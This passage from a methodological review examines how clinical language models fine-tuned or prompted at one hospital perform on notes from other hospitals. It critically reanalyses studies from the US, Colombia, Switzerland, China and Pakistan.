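Pooling notes from several hospitals is the obvious response, and Keloth and colleagues also trained models on all four collections merged, for other researchers to use. There is good reason to expect pooling to help, because it exposes a model to more templates, vocabularies and patients, but it also makes the benefit harder to measure. Testing a pooled model on further notes from the same hospitals gives a held-out score, not an external validation. To estimate how it would do at a fifth hospital, a team would have to train on three collections, test on the fourth, and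 repeat until each had been left out once.

The Colombian group could run a small version of this experiment. It has 2,000 annotated documents from the second hospital and used only 309. Frydman-Gani and colleagues deliberately kept the rest out of training so that they would still have an unseen hospital for testing. Adding those documents now would show how much fine-tuning on the target hospital's notes improves the model's score there. Testing whether training on both hospitals helps elsewhere would require a third hospital.

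### A small loss abroad and a large one across town

The distance between two hospitals is a poor guide to how much performance a model loses when it moves from one to the other. Deng, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Mistral-small on diagnostic texts from a sleep clinic in Bern, Switzerland, to identify six conditions that often accompany sleep disorders or belong to them: stroke, diabetes, abnormal blood fats, high blood pressure, atrial fibrillation and disordered breathing during sleep. Its macro-F1 was 0.92 on 250 Bern records and 0.88 on 250 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a later version of the public American collection. The model had no further training or change of prompt before the second test, although the Bern notes were in German and the MIMIC-IV notes were in English.

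Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Application of the Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers Model*, built a small model at Daping Hospital in Chongqing, China, to assign codes from the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which records the place and severity of an injury. They trained it on 10,827 records from 2013 to 2022, and its accuracy was 0.90 on 2,389 later ones. Accuracy was 0.71 on 244 patients at the Chongqing Emergency Center, in the same city. Tang and colleagues write that performance "slightly decreases", but the share of wrong codes almost tripled, from 10% to 29%.

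| Study | Tested on notes from | Task | Score at home | Score elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frydman-Gani and colleagues | A second Colombian psychiatric hospital | 97 psychiatric concepts | 0.77 to 0.87 (macro-F1) | 0.63 to 0.83 |
| Guevara and colleagues | A second Boston hospital | Social factors | About 0.70 (macro-F1) | 0.55 to 0.57 |
| Deng and colleagues | An American hospital, after training in Switzerland | Six conditions | 0.92 (macro-F1) | 0.88 |
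| Tang and colleagues | A second centre in the same Chinese city | 337 injury codes | 0.90 (accuracy) | 0.71 |

The difficulty of the task probably explains much of the difference. Six broad diagnoses have standard names in every language, and a large multilingual model can recognise most of them before any fine-tuning. Choosing among 337 injury codes requires finer distinctions, and many codes had only a few dozen training examples. The models also differ in size and training. Deng and colleagues used Mistral-small, the 24-billion-weight model that lost 0.05 between the Colombian hospitals. Tang's model is much smaller and appears to have learned language largely from Daping's own trauma records. It also depended heavily on how staff had worded the diagnosis, since its accuracy at home dropped to 0.60 without that field. It beat general Chinese models by three to four points at home, but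 Tang and colleagues did not test those models at the emergency centre, where they might have lost less accuracy.

The patients also differed: traffic crashes caused 44% of the injuries at the emergency centre but 17% in the Daping test set, where falls were more common. This difference can't account for the whole drop. Even if the model had coded only 38% of the crash victims at Daping correctly and every other patient correctly, the most lopsided split that gives 0.90 overall, its accuracy with 44% crash victims would still be 0.73. The real split was surely less extreme, so either the crashes caused different injuries or the emergency centre described and coded them differently. Applying the model's accuracy for each code at Daping to the emergency centre's mix of codes would show how much the injuries contributed.

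The Swiss result may be weaker than it looks. Two sleep physicians labelled the Bern records, with a third settling disagreements, while the American labels came from billing codes. A condition can be coded but missing from the summary, or mentioned in the summary but not coded, so the 0.88 measures agreement with billing as much as correct reading. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to lower sensitivity, which missing codes or missing text could cause as easily as unfamiliar wording. They also chose discharge summaries because these most resembled the Bern texts, which makes the test easier than one on ordinary progress notes. After finding weak results for blood fats and blood pressure at Bern, the team added synonyms to the prompts and adjusted thresholds. If it did this on the same 250 records used for the Bern score, then the 0.92 partly reflects that tuning and the true loss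 is smaller than 0.04.

### Recent general models without fine-tuning

A hospital may not need to fine-tune a model at all. Wang and colleagues tested seven OpenAI models, including GPT-5 and o4-mini, on social factors in notes from Mass General Brigham, using prompts alone. The models classified short passages into seven broad categories, such as housing and health insurance, and 23 narrower ones. With five examples in the prompt, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini reached a macro-F1 of 0.89 on the broad categories, and o4-mini reached 0.88 on the narrow ones. Without examples, o4-mini scored 0.87. It cost less than a cent per passage.

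These figures exceed the 0.53 to 0.84 that fine-tuned models scored in the four-institution study and the 0.71 that Guevara and colleagues reported. Prompting is also easier to adapt to a hospital that defines "unstable housing" differently, because the hospital can rewrite one line of the prompt, while a fine-tuned model keeps the first hospital's definition in its weights. Wang and colleagues conclude, with caveats, that recent models can match published fine-tuned ones on passages that a keyword search has already selected.

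The comparison involves different notes, definitions and scoring rules, however, and the choice of passages favours the Boston models. A keyword system first found passages likely to mention a social factor, and the team drew ten for nearly every narrow category. About 6% of the yes-or-no labels used to score o4-mini were positive. If each category had been ten times rarer and o4-mini's sensitivity and false-alarm rate had stayed the same, its F1 would have dropped from 0.88 to about 0.57. That overstates the effect, because false alarms should be less common in passages unrelated to social matters. Wang and colleagues checked 500 unfiltered passages and found few false alarms, but only 42 of those passages mentioned a social factor, too few to measure sensitivity well.

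In the main test, the keyword search also kept passages with no matching keyword from reaching the models, so the models could not miss them. The keyword system was weak on its own, and did not recognise "Section 8", an American rent subsidy, or identify a patient who owns several homes as having secure housing. In routine use, passages with no matching keyword would be lost before any language model read them.

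The Colombian study comes closer to a fair test because it compared fine-tuning and prompting on the same notes with the same labels. Fine-tuned Mistral-small scored 0.86, against 0.74 for the same model prompted with example phrases. But the study's prompts gave little guidance. The instructions-only version didn't define the concepts, whereas the Boston prompts defined every category and laid out the steps. Most of the errors from the Colombian prompts were false alarms, which written definitions might well have reduced. The models are also older than GPT-5 and o4-mini, and little of their training text was in Spanish.

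A fair comparison of prompted and fine-tuned models would give both the same labelling guide, because knowing the labellers' rules is an advantage. Wang and colleagues attribute one contrary result, in which hand-written rules beat a language model at finding social isolation, to how closely those rules matched the labellers' guide. The comparison would also use models of the same generation. GPT-5 and a fine-tuned LLaMA differ in both method and age, so either could explain a difference in their results. The test notes would be a random sample large enough to include the rarer factors, and the report would state how many labelled notes each approach used, including those used to write the prompt.

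Most importantly, both approaches need to be tested at a second hospital. Wang and colleagues tested within a single health system and took the example passages in their prompts from that system, so their result does not show how well a prompted model works elsewhere. The Colombian figures suggest that the better approach may depend on the size of model a hospital can run. At the second hospital, fine-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored 0.63 to 0.74, and the larger fine-tuned models scored 0.77 to 0.83. The smaller models did no better than Mistral-small did at the first hospital when prompted with a handful of example phrases. Prompting Mistral-small with the same phrases on the 309 Antioquia documents would show whether a hospital with no labels of its own gains more from a small model fine-tuned elsewhere or from a larger one with a good prompt.

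## Local fine-tuning in four New York hospitals

The Colombian models lost accuracy at a hospital whose notes were not in their training data. An obvious fix is to fine-tune a model on the new hospital's notes. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, ran an early direct test of this in four hospitals of one New York health system. Their model used a clinician's admission note to estimate the chance that the patient would be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. The note doesn't contain the outcome, so even a perfect reading of it would often lead to a wrong prediction. But hospital records show who was readmitted, so nobody has to label the notes by hand.

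### One pre-trained model, four hospitals

Rahman and colleagues didn't name the hospitals, but the note counts of the two largest match those that Jiang, Liu and colleagues gave for the same pre-trained model in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (2023). Hospital 1 is therefore Tisch Hospital in Manhattan, and Hospital 2 is NYU Langone Hospital–Brooklyn. Hospitals 3 and 4 must be the system's orthopaedic hospital and its Long Island hospital, which is outside the city, but the counts don't show which is which.

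The model has 109 million weights, making it about one-seventieth the size of the Llama model in the Boston screener. It was pre-trained to fill in hidden words in 7.2 million notes written between 2011 and 2020. These notes came from all four hospitals, with about 60% from Manhattan and 18% from Brooklyn. The study has no external validation.

The team had 222,824 admission notes for fine-tuning, each labelled with whether the patient returned. It trained the model on 161,773 notes from December 2012 to June 2021 and tested it on two other sets. The random test used notes from the same period, and the later test used notes on new patients from July to December 2021. Rahman and colleagues rely mainly on the later test because it is closer to real use. The model could process only the first 512 tokens of each note, which is at most about two fifths of a typical note, since the notes averaged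 about 1,200 words.

### Four ways to fine-tune

- **Global fine-tuning** trains one model on all 161,773 notes from the four hospitals.
- **Local fine-tuning** trains a separate model for each hospital on that hospital's notes alone.
- **Similarity-matched fine-tuning** enlarges the training sets of the two small hospitals with similar notes from the others. The pre-trained model turns each note into a list of numbers, and the program measures how closely two lists agree. The cut-off was the average similarity between notes on the same patient from different visits.
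- **Cluster-based fine-tuning** ignores the hospital, sorts all notes into four groups of similar patients, and trains a model on each group. The groups differed mainly in the patients' age, their number of other illnesses and the length of their notes.

Global fine-tuning already includes each hospital's own notes, so comparing it with local fine-tuning shows whether a hospital does better without the other hospitals' notes. The comparison does not measure how much an outside tool gains from local notes.

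The matching was also loose. It produced training sets of 103,657 notes for Hospital 3 and 107,286 for Hospital 4, each about two thirds of the whole collection. At most 4% of each set could have come from the hospital's own notes. A stricter cut-off would have come closer to borrowing notes only from similar patients, but above a similarity of 0.98 the sets were so small that they contained no readmissions.

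### A gain of six points at the weakest hospital

The table gives results on the later test. AUC is a percentage here, so 50 is guessing.

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local training notes | 102,275 | 51,545 | 4,502 | 3,451 |
| Patients who returned | 14.8% | 13.7% | 9.7% | 14.4% |
| AUC, global | 74.6 | 73.0 | 69.9 | 51.2 |
| AUC, local | 74.0 | 73.2 | 71.6 | 57.2 |
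| AUC, similarity-matched | not tried | not tried | 67.9 | 50.0 |
| AUC, cluster-based | 70.0 | 66.5 | 70.3 | 50.5 |
| Calibration error, global | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Calibration error, local | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

Rahman and colleagues report that local fine-tuning increased AUC by 0.25% to 11.74%. Those are relative changes, and the range leaves out Hospital 1, where AUC fell by 0.87%. The 11.74% increase was at Hospital 4, where AUC rose six points, from 51.2 to 57.2. The 0.25% increase at Hospital 2 was less than 0.2 points.

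A model with an AUC of 57 is of little use on a ward. Jiang and colleagues (2023) ran a model of this kind on live discharge notes in early 2022 and measured an AUC of 78.7. It caught 82% of the patients who returned with a precision of 21%, which means it flagged about 45% of everyone discharged. If the scores of returning and non-returning patients follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 57 would have to flag about three quarters of all patients to catch the same share of returning patients.

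Even the six-point gain at Hospital 4 could be partly due to chance. Rahman and colleagues don't give the number of later notes from each hospital, but if Hospital 4 supplied 2% of them, as it did of the training notes, it had about 440, with about 60 readmissions. An AUC measured on a sample that small has a standard error of about four points. The 1.7-point gain at Hospital 3 could easily be entirely due to chance.

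Local fine-tuning appears even less helpful when measured by the area under the precision–sensitivity curve. This is roughly the precision averaged over all cut-offs, and a model that guesses at random scores the share of patients who returned. At Hospital 4, the global model scored 14.4%, the same as guessing, and the locally fine-tuned model scored 15.6%. At Hospitals 2 and 3, local fine-tuning lowered the score slightly.

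Local fine-tuning improved calibration more clearly. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the risk a model predicts and the share of patients who return, measured in groups of patients with similar predicted risks. Local fine-tuning cut it from 0.27 to 0.08 at Hospital 3 and roughly halved it at Hospitals 1 and 4. Rahman and colleagues write that it improved at every hospital, but their figures for Hospital 2 are 0.22 both before and after tuning. The remaining errors are large. At Hospital 4, the locally tuned model's error was 0.22, while a program that gave every patient a risk of zero would have an error of 0.14, the share of patients who returned.

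A hospital could also correct the predicted risks without retraining, by using a sample of local notes to rescale the global model's output. This would leave the ranking of patients, and so the AUC, unchanged. Rahman and colleagues didn't try it, so we can't tell how much of the improvement in calibration depended on fine-tuning.

The cluster-based results are probably too pessimistic. The team scored each cluster separately and averaged the scores, so each patient was compared only with similar patients. The global model's AUC also includes easier comparisons, such as a frail 80-year-old against a healthy 25-year-old. Scoring the same global model only on patients over 60 lowers its AUC from 73.6 to 64.8. A fair test would score the global model within the same four clusters.

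### Before and after July 2021

The random test rules out a shortage of notes, a common problem at small sites, as the main explanation for the results at Hospital 4.

| AUC | Random test | Later test |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital 3, global | 71.2 | 69.9 |
| Hospital 3, similarity-matched | 75.1 | 67.9 |
| Hospital 4, global | 70.9 | 51.2 |
| Hospital 4, similarity-matched | 74.8 | 50.0 |

On notes from the training period, the global model did about as well at Hospital 4 as at Hospital 3. Its score then fell almost 20 points at Hospital 4 but barely one at Hospital 3. With samples of the size estimated above, 20 points is more than three standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. The two hospitals also had similar numbers of training notes, 3,451 and 4,502, so a shortage of notes can't explain why performance fell sharply at only one of them.

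The two tests differ in their patients as well as their dates. The team split the data for the random test by note, so a patient's other notes could be in the training set, while the later test had only new patients. The pre-training corpus also covered most of the same years as the random test. The model had therefore probably been trained on notes from many of the random test's patients, which could have raised its scores on that test.

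Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, only partly supports that suspicion. At Hospital 4 it rose from 2.14 on the random test, the lowest of the four hospitals, to 3.01 on the later test. But it also reached about 3.0 at the other three, so the model predicted the later notes from Hospital 4 about as well as those from the other hospitals. Unfamiliar wording is therefore a poor explanation for a failure at only one hospital.

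There is also some evidence against the idea that familiar patients inflate scores. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a newer model from the same health system on notes from 2024, then removed every patient who appeared in its training data. AUC rose slightly, from 76.5 to 77. The removed patients were 13 years older on average, which may have made their outcomes harder to predict. However, this test used later notes. Familiarity could help more in a random split, which puts notes from the same patient and the same months in both the training and test sets.

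Something may have changed at Hospital 4, such as its patients, its admission template or the reasons people came back. A change in patients' age or illness is unlikely to explain the result alone, because the global model had an AUC of 58 even among the most severely ill patients. Rahman and colleagues don't break the hospital's patients down by period. Plotting the model's AUC there month by month would at least show whether it dropped suddenly, as it might after a change of template, or declined gradually.

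Adding matched notes raised scores on the random test by about four points at both small hospitals, but lowered scores on the later test by two points at Hospital 3 and one at Hospital 4. A developer with only a random held-out set would have chosen matching and deployed the model that did worse on later notes. Testing on held-out notes from the same months as the training notes detects overfitting to individual notes, but not overfitting to that period.

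### Change over the following years

Other work in the same health system shows a steadier decline. For readmission, Jiang and colleagues (2023) report an AUC of 84.1 on random held-out notes and 80.2 on notes from later in 2021, and then the 78.7 from the live trial in 2022. (They used discharge notes, which tell the model more than admission notes do, so these scores are higher than Rahman's.)

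Jiang and colleagues (2025) followed the decline further. They trained the main version of their model, Lang1, which has a billion weights, on 80 billion tokens of clinical text written between 2003 and 2023, mixed with general web text. They then fine-tuned it to predict readmission, using notes up to May 2021. Both Lang1 and the older 109-million-weight model did worse on notes from the rest of 2021 than on notes from the training period, and worse again on notes from 2024. Lang1's pre-training included notes written after 2021, so exposure to recent writing wasn't enough to keep its predictions up to date. In their comparisons, adding more recent notes to the pre-training helped the billion-weight model but not one with 100 million weights.

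The readmission rate stayed between 10.7% and 11.3% throughout, so the decline came from a change in the notes, the patients or the reasons for readmission.

Pre-training seems to slow the decline. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* compared how well pre-trained and simple models predicted readmission, death and long stays from records of coded diagnoses, drugs and tests. After five to nine years, AUC had fallen by an average of 3% for the pre-trained transformer model and 7% for the simple one. A locally tuned tool therefore becomes less accurate over time, and a hospital that relies on one has to repeat its own test on new notes.

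### How many local notes a hospital needs

In the New York studies, additional notes improved AUC less as the training set grew. When Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned on equal numbers of notes from Hospitals 1 and 2, AUC rose fastest between 100 and 1,000 notes and slowly after 10,000. Jiang and colleagues (2023) needed about 10,000 labelled notes to reach an AUC of 75 with the pre-trained model, and ten times as many with a model without pre-training. Going from 10,000 notes to 392,336 added only about two points.

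The number of notes doesn't fully explain the differences between hospitals, because the model did better at Hospital 1 than at Hospital 2 even with equal numbers of notes. The team also chose its training settings on the full collection and reused them at every hospital. Settings chosen for a few thousand notes might have worked better at Hospitals 3 and 4.

Fine-tuning on another hospital's notes can sometimes work about as well as fine-tuning on local ones. Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested Lang1 on readmissions at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, which was not in its pre-training data. The model reached an AUC of 66.4 after fine-tuning on about 362,000 New York notes and 67.7 after fine-tuning on about 37,000 Boston notes. Each figure has a margin of 1.4 points either way, so the two are hard to tell apart. A general Llama model of the same size did better after New York notes (60.8)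 than after Boston notes (58.3). That advantage largely disappeared when the team cut the New York set to the size of the Boston one, so for this model the number of notes mattered more than their source.

Newer evidence on smaller amounts comes from intensive care. In *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model*, Hur, Kwak and colleagues (2026) used seven public collections of records, four from the United States and one each from the Netherlands, Switzerland and Austria. A program wrote out each laboratory result, drug and measurement as a line of text, and a language model translated the Dutch and German words into English. The study used no clinicians' notes. The tasks included predicting death, length of stay and kidney injury.

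Hur and colleagues trained a model on one collection and adapted it to another with either 10% or all of the target's training data, repeating this for every pair. With all the data, the adapted model came close to one trained only at the target, so training elsewhere first added little once local data were plentiful. With 10%, it did about as well as a standard method that requires someone to match 48 variables by hand at each hospital, so the main benefit was saving staff time. The team didn't test the models with no local data, which would have shown how much the 10% contributed.

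Ten per cent also means very different amounts at different hospitals. Based on the sizes of the collections, it ranges from about 540 intensive-care stays in the smallest to about 7,900 in the largest, so a hospital planning its own project needs to know the number of stays rather than the percentage.

Jang, Yoon and Lee (2025), in *PULSE-ICU*, pre-trained and tuned a model on coded intensive-care records from Boston and tested it on records from other hospitals. Without local tuning, its AUC was about 65. On records from Bern, tuning on 1% of the local data, at most about 315 stays, raised the AUC to between 81 and 86, depending on which part of a stay the model read. When tuned on 30% of the local data, the model outperformed one trained from scratch on all of it, except on eICU, the largest collection.

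Hur and colleagues also tested the equivalent of global fine-tuning, and their results differed from Rahman's. Their best method had a higher average AUC when trained on all seven collections together than when trained on each site alone (78.8 versus 77.6). Although the individual gains of 0.5 to 1.6 points were about as large as the variation between repeated runs, all seven sites improved. In New York, local fine-tuning matched or beat the global model everywhere except Hospital 1.

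One possible reason is that Hospital 1 supplied 63% of the New York training notes, so the global model was trained largely on Manhattan notes, while no single collection dominated Hur's data to that extent. Another is that Hur and colleagues tested on random patients held out from each collection, not on later patients. In New York, matched notes from other hospitals also looked helpful on that kind of test.

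A hospital can reduce the number of labelled examples it needs by continuing a model's pre-training on its own unlabelled records. In *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, researchers started with a model trained on the coded records of 2.57 million Stanford patients and continued its pre-training on local records from a children's hospital and from Boston. The model then needed fewer than 1% of the labelled examples to match a conventional model trained on all of them.

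These figures are harder to reach for a screening tool. Hospital 4's 3,451 notes were already labelled and included about 500 readmissions. For a condition as rare as brain fog in Cagan and colleagues' sample, the same number of notes would contain only about 100 cases, and clinicians would have to label every note. If the hospital also wants to know whether its tool still works after a change like the one at Hospital 4, it has to set aside the most recent notes for testing, although it would most like to train on those.

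## Medical language models tested on notes from Pakistan and China

Rahman and colleagues in New York used a model pre-trained on millions of notes from the same four hospitals. Few hospitals can do that. Most would start from a model pre-trained elsewhere on medical text, such as journal articles or an American hospital's records, and hope it can handle unfamiliar notes. In *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026) tested four such models at Shaukat Khanum Memorial Cancer Hospital in Pakistan.

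### Two hundred notes from a cancer hospital

Six clinical experts labelled 200 notes, one per patient: 50 discharge summaries and 150 progress notes. The models had three tasks. They had to mark every problem, test and treatment in a note, mark nine details of drug treatment such as dose and side effects, and answer questions about a note. The team fine-tuned one copy of each model on public American data sets and another on the Pakistani notes, then tested both copies on both sources. Only 120 to 160 Pakistani notes went into training. (The paper gives two different splits.)

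The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the four models. ROUGE-L measures how much of an answer's wording matches the reference answer in the same order.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Problems, tests, treatments (F1) | Drug details (F1) | Questions (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | American | 0.84 to 0.87 | 0.94 to 0.96 | 0.93 to 0.95 |
| American | Pakistani | 0.58 to 0.71 | 0.77 to 0.78 | 0.29 to 0.60 |
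| Pakistani | Pakistani | 0.78 to 0.83 | 0.86 to 0.91 | 0.79 to 0.90 |
| Pakistani | American | 0.42 to 0.62 | 0.65 to 0.71 | 0.35 to 0.57 |

The F1 score of every model tuned on American notes fell by at least 0.15 on Pakistani notes. Tuning on Pakistani notes instead raised F1 on those notes by 0.08 to 0.20 and took under two hours on one graphics card.

The models had different kinds of medical pre-training, so one can check whether the kind mattered. These are the scores on Pakistani notes after the models were tuned on American ones.

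| Model | Weights (millions) | Pre-training text | Problems, tests, treatments (F1) | Questions (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron base | 354 | Hospital notes, journal articles, Wikipedia | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| BioMegatron | 334 | Journal articles, Wikipedia, news, web text | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| ClinicalBERT | 135 | Hospital notes | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| BioBERT | 107 | Journal articles | 0.70 | 0.38 |

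Pre-training on hospital notes gave no visible protection. GatorTron, whose training text included notes from Florida and Boston, did worst at marking concepts. The two larger models did better on the questions than the two smaller ones, whatever they had been trained on. Four models are too few to settle this, and the team didn't fine-tune a general model of similar size, so the study can't show whether medical pre-training helped, or by how much.

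Some of the loss may come from labelling, because different people labelled the American and Pakistani notes. A model tuned on one set learns where its annotators start and end a phrase as well as what the phrase means.

### The locally tuned models on American data

In the last row of the first table, the locally tuned models scored 0.25 to 0.41 lower on American notes than the models tuned on American notes did, across problems, tests and treatments. The row shows that tuning carried over poorly in both directions. It doesn't show that local tuning made a model forget its American training, because Hasheminasab and colleagues tuned the two copies separately from the same starting point, and the Pakistani copy never had that training. To measure forgetting, the team would have to take a model already tuned on American notes, tune it further on Pakistani ones, and score it on the American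 test before and after.

The models generally lost more performance when trained on Pakistani notes and tested on American ones than the reverse. The American notes were about four times as long, so the American training sets contained several times as much text. This alone could explain the gap, without any differences between the hospitals.

Poor scores on American notes don't matter much to a hospital that wants a screener only for its own patients, unless it plans to share the tool or merge with a hospital whose clinicians write notes differently.

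### ChatGPT without tuning

Hasheminasab and colleagues also ran ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) without fine-tuning. Its F1 for problems, tests and treatments was 0.91 on the Pakistani notes, higher than any of the locally tuned models, and 0.77 on the American ones. They present ChatGPT as the exception to the pattern.

The comparison with the medical models is probably not like for like. ChatGPT's sensitivity equals its accuracy to four decimal places in all four concept-marking tests. That happens when someone averages sensitivity over all labels in proportion to how common they are, and the medical models' figures don't show it. Accuracy is then the fairer comparison, and on the Pakistani notes ChatGPT's was 0.91 for problems, tests and treatments and 0.87 for drug details. The locally tuned models reached 0.93 to 0.95 and 0.97 to 0.98. (Accuracy flatters all of them, since most words in a note belong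 to no concept.)

ChatGPT's two scores can still be compared with each other, and they suggest that the Pakistani notes were no harder to read than the American ones. If so, the medical models did worse on the Pakistani notes mainly because of what they had learned from fine-tuning on American data.

### Patient messages at a Chinese internet hospital

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, compared a fine-tuned model with untuned ones on messages from a second site. The task was to assign one of eight purposes, such as renewing a prescription or asking about a test result, to each message that patients typed into the online portal of a public hospital in Guangdong. Two annotators labelled 4,814 messages. The team fine-tuned MacBERT, a small Chinese model, on 80% of them and tested on the rest. The team then labelled 497 messages from Haodf, a national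 consultation website, and ran the same models on them unchanged.

| Model | Weights | Set-up | F1 at home | F1 on Haodf | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacBERT | 0.1 billion | Fine-tuned | 0.680 | 0.582 | 0.098 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | Untuned, general | 0.585 | 0.389 | 0.196 |
| HuatuoGPT-II | 7 billion | Untuned, medical | 0.595 | 0.390 | 0.205 |

These F1 scores are averages across the eight categories, weighted by category size. The abstract gives HuatuoGPT-II's score on Haodf as 0.190, but the table gives 0.390, and only the table's figure falls within the reported interval of 0.349 to 0.431.

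HuatuoGPT-II, which was trained on Chinese biomedical text, scored one point higher than the general model on in-domain data and had no advantage on Haodf. The two models have different origins, so this is weak evidence about the effect of medical training, but it is consistent with the Pakistani results.

### Can an untuned model overfit to a site?

Leaving a model untuned doesn't protect a tool against site shift, although people sometimes recommend it because a model's weights can't overfit to a hospital's data without training on it. Neither 7-billion-weight model was tuned on labelled messages from Guangdong, and both models' scores still fell by twice as much as those of MacBERT, which was. A drop at a second site is therefore poor evidence of overfitting, because whatever lowered the untuned models' scores probably lowered MacBERT's too.

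Other parts of the set-up did come from Guangdong. Xu and colleagues found the eight categories by using a program to group the hospital's messages, then refined the definitions on 500 of those messages. So even an untuned model given these categories is doing a task designed around one hospital.

I think the prompt is the likeliest reason the drop was so large. It listed the category names without their definitions. The annotators followed written rules, including one for messages with several requests, and MacBERT had 3,851 examples of how they applied them. "How should I move my leg after surgery?" could be a follow-up question or a rehabilitation question, and the names alone don't show which the annotators would choose. Because the team labelled Haodf by the same rules, what MacBERT had learned about them still helped there. Its smaller drop may therefore reflect familiarity with the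 labels more than robustness to new language.

Written definitions may not be enough either. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort English-language patient messages by urgency, using a guideline with definitions, decision flowcharts and worked examples. They then changed 114 of its 300 labels. In their main test, the best prompted model, given twelve examples, had a macro-F1 of 0.475, against 0.378 for a fine-tuned BioBERT. This reverses the Chinese ranking, though the intervals overlap and BioBERT was trained on Sonnet's uncorrected labels.

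Xu and colleagues write that the users also differed, with Haodf's patients more often wanting a first opinion and the hospital's portal handling more chronic illness. Prescription renewals, common in chronic illness, were MacBERT's easiest category, with an F1 of about 0.94. If renewals fell from 20% of messages to 5% and messages with an F1 of 0.60 took their place, the overall F1 would fall by about 0.05, half of MacBERT's loss, even if the model did as well as before on each kind of message. The paper doesn't give the actual mix on Haodf, but it could be worked out from the labels and links the team has released for all 497 messages.

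Running the untuned models again with the annotators' definitions and a few examples from Guangdong would separate the prompt's effect from other possible causes of the 20-point gap between sites. If scores rose at both sites but the gap stayed the same, the prompt would not be the cause. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions apply only to models without examples or tuning.

### Diagnoses from Boston to Minnesota

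The Chinese study compared a tiny tuned model with larger untuned ones, whereas *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared each model with its own untuned version. The researchers fine-tuned four models with 70 billion weights, two general and two medical, on 17,057 notes from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The models had to name the disease, explain the diagnosis and decide whether the note contained enough evidence to be sure of it.

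On 908 notes from the University of Minnesota, the tuned models' accuracy in naming the disease was 0.16 to 0.19 higher than that of their untuned versions. These notes averaged 955 words, compared with 1,640 for the Boston notes. The untuned models' accuracy on the Boston test was only about 0.2.

The tuned models' accuracy at recognising uncertain diagnoses fell from between 0.59 and 0.66 in Boston to an average of 0.50 in Minnesota. The Colombian models that Frydman-Gani and colleagues tested at a second hospital showed the same pattern, performing worse there than at their original hospital but better than untuned models.

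Part of the gain probably comes from the models having been trained on the same task. Zhou and colleagues created uncertain cases at both hospitals by removing some of the evidence from notes, and language-model agents did most of the labelling at both by the same diagnostic criteria. The tuned models had therefore been trained on notes altered in the same way as the Minnesota ones, and the labelling rules did not change between hospitals, whereas they may have in Pakistan. The result is good evidence that a learned task can carry over to differently written notes, but weaker evidence about performance at a hospital with its own labels.

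Starting from a medical model didn't help much here either. After tuning, the medical model BioLLaMA was the weakest of the four at recognising uncertainty in Boston, and a general model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, was the strongest. They ranked the same way at naming diseases left out of training.

### Published medical text or the hospital's own notes

The closest comparison of medical text with local notes comes from the New York health system. Jiang and colleagues compared Lang1, their model pre-trained partly on the system's own records, with a Llama model of the same size that had continued its pre-training on published biomedical text. They fine-tuned both on New York notes, using from 100 to 362,259 labelled examples, and Lang1 did better every time. The gap was widest with 100 examples, at 17.9 points of AUC, so pre-training on clinical notes rather than journal articles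 mattered most for a hospital with few labels.

Pre-training on local notes was not enough by itself. Before fine-tuning, Lang1's predictions of outcomes such as readmission stayed close to chance, however much text it had been trained on. Pre-training also took about 30 days on 64 graphics processors and cost around $180,000.

Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), however, found that an untuned general model did better than a fine-tuned clinical one. In *ClinicRealm*, they predicted deaths in hospital from notes written in the first 24 hours at Beth Israel Deaconess. Untuned DeepSeek-R1 had an AUC of 90.8, compared with 88.0 for GatorTron, which was pre-trained on notes from the same hospital and fine-tuned for the task. Jiang and colleagues also found that death was the one outcome an untuned model predicted well in New York, with an AUC of 94.2. They suggest that the warning signs of death are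 well described in published medicine. If so, a very large general model would already have learned them.

The two groups got different results for predicting readmission. The best untuned model in *ClinicRealm* had an AUC of 87.6 on Boston discharge summaries, while the best untuned model in New York scored no higher than 71 on any outcome except death. Lang1, which was fine-tuned on Boston notes, scored about 20 points below the *ClinicRealm* figure on Boston data. The Boston data sets came from different periods and Lang1 was limited to 512 tokens, but the gap is large, and the two groups may also have defined or sampled readmissions differently. Clinicians who reviewed the reasoning behind *ClinicRealm*'s readmission predictions rated its accuracy 2.8 out of 5.

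Comparisons of medical and general models on exam-style questions are also hard to interpret, because the models often belong to different generations. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), medical training improved two small models by about 17% and 20% over their starting points, but an untuned Qwen3 model with eight billion weights had the highest average. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* also found that most medical models scored below several general ones, but cautions that the models differ too much in age and scale to conclude that medical tuning doesn't work. A hospital choosing a model today can reasonably prefer a newer general one, but these comparisons don't show whether adapting that model would help.

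### Losing general ability

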